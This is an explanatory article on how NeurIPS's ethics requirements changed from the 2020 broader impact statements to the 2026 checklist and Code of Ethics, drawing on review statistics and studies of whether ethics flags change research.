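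Domingos complained in The Spectator that his critics treated his opposition to politics in AI as a denial that ethics matters. Some people, including Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, distinguished the two. Etzioni told GeekWire that considering the ethical impact of AI research was "absolutely essential", but he also found it hard to disagree with Domingos about online attacks and people's refusal to allow a free exchange of ideas. He was speaking only for himself, and he had proposed an ethical oath for AI developers in 2018, so it was hard to accuse him of indifference to ethics. Objecting to the attacks did not require agreeing with Domingos about the review, and people who disliked his behavior could still want to know how NeurIPS made its decisions.

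### The risk of box-ticking

Other critics worried that the new requirements would achieve too little, and some wanted much more attention to ethics. The organisers of a workshop at the 2020 conference told VentureBeat, in *NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020), that companies could use the idea of "AI for good" for "ethics-washing", looking responsible without changing what they do. An impact statement could easily serve the same purpose, though the organisers were not talking about the statements in particular.

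Prunkl and colleagues gave the most careful analysis of this risk, in February 2021. They supported the requirement's aims but worried that empty statements could give readers a false sense of security, and that other statements might be misleading or too speculative. They also thought that asking for a short section might suggest that anyone can work out a technology's social effects in a few paragraphs. They pointed out that nobody would ask a social scientist to add a statement on whether a computer could feasibly apply a given definition of fairness.

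Prunkl and colleagues also argued that authors had little reason to spend time on a section that barely affected acceptance, and that companies had commercial and legal reasons to play down the dangers of their own research. UK Research and Innovation, a British funding body, had dropped a separate impact section from its applications because it wanted researchers to consider impact throughout the project. Prunkl and colleagues feared that the NeurIPS statement would also make ethics look like an afterthought.

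Finally, they warned that the requirement might polarise researchers along political or institutional lines. The December dispute was an example of this, but it began with the ethics review, and the quarrels over Gebru and the conference's name made it much worse, so it would be unfair to blame the statement for most of the polarisation.

Researchers complain that university ethics boards are slow, bureaucratic and inconsistent, but surveys suggest that they generally regard the boards as useful and necessary. This gives some reason to hope that researchers could also accept an imperfect system at NeurIPS, though NeurIPS set its authors and reviewers a much harder task.

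Prunkl and colleagues proposed four kinds of remedy. Organisers should explain what the statements are for and how reviewers assess them. They should offer authors examples, training and access to experts, without making the guidance so detailed that everyone writes the same thing. They should encourage effort by rewarding good statements, for example with prizes and citations. And they should collect evidence on how well the requirement works and discuss in public whether to keep it. Prunkl and colleagues thought it should continue only if its benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

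Their first remedy, publishing the criteria for rejection, would also have made Domingos's charge easier to test. They warned that researchers will resist a process if they suspect that political opinions influence its decisions, and that secrecy encourages this suspicion.

One of their suggested incentives could have worsened the problem he was worried about. They encouraged conferences to include the statements in peer review, and mentioned rejecting papers with unsatisfactory statements as one option. Authors would probably take more care if a weak statement could get their paper rejected. But the acceptance of many more papers would then depend on reviewers' opinions about society, and authors might write whatever they thought reviewers wanted to read.

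## The checklist that replaced the statement, 2021 to 2026

In March 2021 NeurIPS stopped requiring a separate broader impact statement and introduced a checklist of questions on reproducibility, limitations, ethics and societal impact. The program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), announced the change in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*. Authors answered yes, no or not applicable. The question on societal impact, as Ashurst and colleagues quote it, was "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" The chairs generally preferred a yes but expected some authors to answer no, and said that a no was not grounds for rejection.

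They also promised to tell reviewers to reward authors for being open about possible harm. This partly addressed Jessica Hullman's worry that a frank statement could get its authors into trouble, but reviewers could still flag a paper over a danger its authors had disclosed.

Authors could now discuss harm anywhere in the paper, but the discussion counted towards the page limit. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra page for societal impact. As Ashurst and colleagues pointed out, authors could use it for something else, so including a paragraph on surveillance could mean leaving out another experiment. On the other hand, putting the 2020 statement in a separate section after the main text had kept the subject apart from the research.

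### Why the chairs changed the rule

The chairs said they had read a survey of the 2020 authors, listened to the workshop on broader impacts at that year's conference, studied similar efforts elsewhere and talked to researchers inside and outside the field. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they wrote about it. NeurIPS had used a reproducibility checklist since 2019, so authors already knew the format.

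The chairs did not mention the Twitter dispute. Ashurst and colleagues thought negative attitudes to the requirement might have contributed, but their only direct evidence was the chairs' reference to author feedback. The announcement came about three months after the dispute, which suggests a link. The decision is weaker evidence for one, because Domingos had objected first to the ethics review, and the chairs kept it and greatly expanded it. Authors had also complained about ordinary problems with the statement, such as unclear expectations and a lack of examples, and those complaints are enough to explain the change.

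NeurIPS answered one criticism from the dispute by publishing criteria for ethics review. *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021) acknowledged that no public guidelines had existed before. The drafting committee, which included legal scholars and AI ethics researchers, started from guidelines that the organisers had given to the 2020 ethics reviewers but that authors under review could not read. Bengio and his co-authors credited requests for transparency from researchers, including Prunkl's and Nanayakkara's groups.

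### Fewer authors discussed harm

Once the statement was optional, most authors left it out. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 32.9%. In 2020, about 90% of papers had included a statement that did more than opt out. Liu's group checked only a dozen of the more than 1,500 papers without a match, and found no discussions that the search had missed.

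The impact statements that researchers still wrote were no longer than before, with a median of 113 words in the main text, and few were practical, even though these researchers may have been the ones who took impact most seriously. In a random sample of 231 statements, Liu and colleagues found that 11% proposed a way to reduce harm and only five described steps already taken to do so. More than a third discussed benefits, although NeurIPS had asked only about harms.

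Many authors passed responsibility to someone else. Some told practitioners to take care, without saying how, and others left the problem to future research. One team wrote that clustering methods in general can raise problems of fairness and privacy, and that its own work would add no new ones. That may well be true of one paper, but if every author in a subfield reasons this way, nobody has to deal with the problem.

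### Ethics review on a larger scale

Ethics review continued separately from the checklist. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) described it as "educational, not prohibitive". NeurIPS recruited 105 ethics reviewers, up from 22 the year before, and assigned them to every flagged paper, even those with weak technical reviews. The ethics reviewers could not reject papers themselves, but the program chairs could.

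Technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. Eight papers were accepted conditionally, and all eight eventually got in. The program chairs rejected one paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions. The chairs did not describe the paper, but they gave more explanation than NeurIPS had for any of the four rejections in 2020. A separate track for datasets and benchmarks also rejected a paper partly for ethical reasons.

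Liu and colleagues wrote that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021. This is a mistake, since in February 2020 Ofer had already quoted the clause that allowed such rejections.

Whether a paper received a flag depended heavily on who reviewed it. In an experiment, NeurIPS gave the same 882 papers to two independent committees. Reviewers on one committee flagged 23 papers and reviewers on the other flagged 22, but only three papers received flags from both. Flagging at random would have produced an average overlap of about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 / 882), so the flags were not arbitrary.

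The ethics reviewers often disagreed too. Bengio and Raji's figures imply that, among papers with two ethics reviews, the reviewers disagreed about whether there was an ethical issue in about 26%, both saw one in about 39%, and neither did in about 35%. This disagreement supports Domingos's premise that ethical judgments are contested.

Some technical reviewers had flagged papers merely because the results were badly presented. Others had missed obvious cases, so late in the process the program chairs searched the submissions for withdrawn datasets and for topics such as surveillance and face generation.

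Screening flagged papers before a full ethics review can save a lot of work. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs leading conferences on language technology, did this in 2024. According to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), reviewers flagged 391 papers, but the ethics chairs found that only 75 needed a full review. Of the 56 outcomes listed, one was "no issue" and four were recommendations to reject.

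Liu's group also read 96 ethics reviews of 50 NeurIPS papers from 2021. Two thirds of the reviews recommended adding something to the paper, usually more discussion or documentation, and 6% recommended removing something. One reviewer suggested dropping experiments that predicted whether people were attractive. Authors replied to 56 of the reviews and were always open to at least some of the suggestions. They had good reason to agree, because NeurIPS had not yet decided whether to accept their papers. The sample also leaves out 215 rejected papers whose ethics reviews were private.

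The number of flagged papers grew over the next two years, when NeurIPS (2023) counted 474 in 2022 and 502 in 2023:

| Year | Flagged in main track | Flagged in datasets track |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 265 of 9,122 (2.9%) | 10 |
| 2022 | 362 of 10,411 (3.5%) | 112 of 447 (25.1%) |
| 2023 | 395 of 12,345 (3.2%) | 107 of 976 (11.0%) |

The 2022 figures are uncertain because that year's ethics chairs originally counted 419 papers in the main track and 81 in the datasets track.

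The 2023 chairs thought the lower rates meant that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. A change to the review form could also explain the small fall in the main track. In 2022 reviewers could flag a paper without giving a reason, and NeurIPS found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of the 115 papers flagged that way. In 2023 reviewers had to name at least one area of concern. The steep fall in the datasets track is better evidence for the chairs' view, but 50 of the 81 papers in that track's original 2022 count had no apparent issue, so reviewers may just have become more careful.

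NeurIPS does not seem to have published comparable totals for 2024, 2025 or 2026, so outsiders cannot check whether rejections remain rare. Chen and Lakkaraju (2024), who chaired the 2024 ethics review, described the same advisory process. In its latest call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) reserved rejection for rare papers that had "grossly violated" its ethical code. The conference has grown much larger, with 21,575 main-track submissions in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). At the 2023 rate, reviewers would have flagged about 690 of them.

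### The Code of Ethics and the 2026 rules

NeurIPS drafted a Code of Ethics in 2022 and adopted it in 2023. The current text is in the *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026), which sets out the conference's rules for authors and reviewers. Much of the code concerns how researchers treat people during the research. Researchers must, for example, pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum wage, and obtain consent when they create a dataset about real people or explain why they could not. The code also turns the objection to the Duke footage into a general rule that researchers may not use datasets their creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise them.

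The code has few outright bans based on how research might later be used. NeurIPS mostly asks authors to consider and disclose risks. It does not accept research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems", and it prohibits circulating work that facilitates illegal activity. It doesn't explain what happens when work is legal in one country and illegal in another, although the 2022 chairs had warned that laws and ethical standards differ. NeurIPS also "strongly discourages" work that could be used to deny people rights such as privacy or free speech, a description broad enough to fit much of computer vision. Authors can now read the rules before they submit, but reviewers still have to make contestable judgments in applying them.

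The 2026 handbook requires the checklist but explicitly does not require a section titled "broader impacts". Authors still have nine pages. The checklist has become more demanding since 2021, when authors could choose whether to justify their answers and whether to publish them. By 2025, according to the instructions reproduced in *FormCoach* (2025), authors had to justify every answer in a sentence or two, and NeurIPS published the final checklist with the paper. NeurIPS rejected papers without a checklist before review. The question on society again covers both positive and negative impacts, as the 2020 statement did.

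NeurIPS still tells reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a ground for rejection. But a note on the review form lists failure to discuss "dual-use implications", meaning possible harmful as well as beneficial uses, as an example of a clear ethics concern. Reviewers may then ask for a revision or recommend rejection without consulting an ethics reviewer. An author with a plainly dangerous method who answers "no" therefore faces a higher risk of rejection than the general guidance suggests.

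Although the separate ethics review has become more advisory, ethics now has a bigger formal role in technical review than it had when Domingos complained. Unlike in 2020, it affects ordinary scores. The two highest scores are for papers with "no unaddressed ethical considerations", and unaddressed ones are among the reasons for giving the lowest. Reviewers who request an ethics review over a concern are not supposed to lower the score for it until the ethics reviewers have reported.

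### One paper under three sets of rules

Suppose a team submits a new method for recognising faces in blurry street-camera footage, and has trained it on photographs collected from the web without asking the people in them.

In 2020 the team would have had to write a broader impact statement, which would not have counted toward the eight-page limit. Ethics reviewers would have assessed the paper only if it was flagged and had strong technical reviews, and the team could not have read the ethics reviewers' guidelines in advance.

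Under the 2021 rules, the team could have answered "no" to the question about negative impacts and written nothing more. Any discussion of surveillance would have had to fit into the paper's nine pages. A flag would have brought in ethics reviewers regardless of the technical scores, and the team could have replied to them. Even if no reviewer had noticed a problem, the chairs' late search for surveillance papers might have found the paper.

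In 2026 the team must also state whether its work conforms to the Code of Ethics. The photographs may cause more difficulty than the method, because the code has a specific rule on consent but does not ban face recognition. Under the code, though, nobody should use surveillance to predict characteristics such as race or sexuality, so adding that function would make the paper much harder to defend. A reviewer could request an ethics review over consent or human rights, or report a clear violation directly to the area chair.

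In all three years, the program chairs could have rejected the paper on ethical grounds or accepted it, perhaps after the team had replaced the photographs.

### Does the checklist make ethics look like bureaucracy?

In *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) called the checklist "long and tedious", said that it did not reach a paper's readers, and argued that such checklists lead researchers to see ethics statements as bureaucracy. They wanted NeurIPS to reconsider its approach and music conferences to require a separate page on ethics.

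The point about readers is somewhat overstated, since NeurIPS publishes the checklist in the same file as the paper, though at the very end, where few people are likely to look. Barnett's group did not study NeurIPS checklists, and its evidence from music conferences is mixed. At one conference, where the statement was optional, only 37 of 133 papers had one, averaging 169 words, the same as at NeurIPS in 2020. At another, which required a statement, 49 of the 50 AI papers included one, but many statements followed the wording of the guidelines and covered little beyond funding and consent.

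The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another leading conference in the field, has kept a rule close to the 2020 NeurIPS one. ICML's 2026 call for papers requires a separate impact statement, which does not count towards the page limit. But authors whose work has only familiar consequences may copy a supplied sentence saying that the work has many consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML warns that the sentence will be visible if a reviewer later flags the paper. Many authors can therefore meet the requirement with less effort than justifying an answer on the NeurIPS checklist.

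Checklist answers can be just as perfunctory. *ModHiFi* (2025) answered "no" to the question on broader impacts because its research was foundational and had no particular application, much as theorists had opted out in 2020. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a paper on using language models in peer review, answered "yes" to following the Code of Ethics and added that it had identified no negative societal impacts, but its next answer listed some, including people gaming the system through citations.

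The best large-scale evidence comes from language research. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for several conferences, drew largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist for its own. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed 73,922 answers and justifications from EMNLP 2025, a major language research conference. It found that 53% of authors dismissed potential risks or social impacts, and called this "surface compliance". Some of those authors may have been right that their work posed little risk, but the figure makes it hard to argue that a checklist solved the problem of empty statements.

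### Do ethics flags change the research?

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, September 2026) gives the most direct evidence on what researchers do after a reviewer flags their paper. The study followed papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes all its submissions and reviews. Flags there rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of 2,498 flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. Nishi's group found later public versions of 446 of these and compared each with the original, looking for changes that addressed the reviewer's concern.

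They found no relevant change in 217 papers. In another 153, the changes were mainly to the wording, such as an added paragraph on limitations. Only 76 papers, or 17%, had new methods or procedures, such as safety tests, the removal of identifying details or limits on access to data.

The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Three of the 25 authors invited to interviews agreed. One had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared peer review to a "coin flip".

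These results are a poor measure of how often ethics review fails. Nishi's group counted flags from technical reviewers, and at NeurIPS in 2021 many flagged papers had no ethical issue. If ICLR reviewers made similar mistakes, some authors were right to change nothing. The study may underestimate the effect of flags because it leaves out researchers who abandoned a project because of one. It could also overestimate the effect, since some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for other reasons.

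It also looks only at rejected or withdrawn papers, whose authors no longer had to satisfy the reviewers. A conference has much more power when it makes acceptance conditional, as NeurIPS did with the eight papers in 2021. Nishi and colleagues expected similar behaviour at other conferences but could not run the same test on NeurIPS, because it publishes rejected papers only if the authors agree.

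They proposed that authors resubmitting a paper should confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer at the new conference could then review the concern again. This would make it harder for authors to drop a promise after a rejection, but it would also make them answer repeatedly for mistaken flags. Requiring disclosure only after an ethics reviewer had confirmed the original concern would be fairer.
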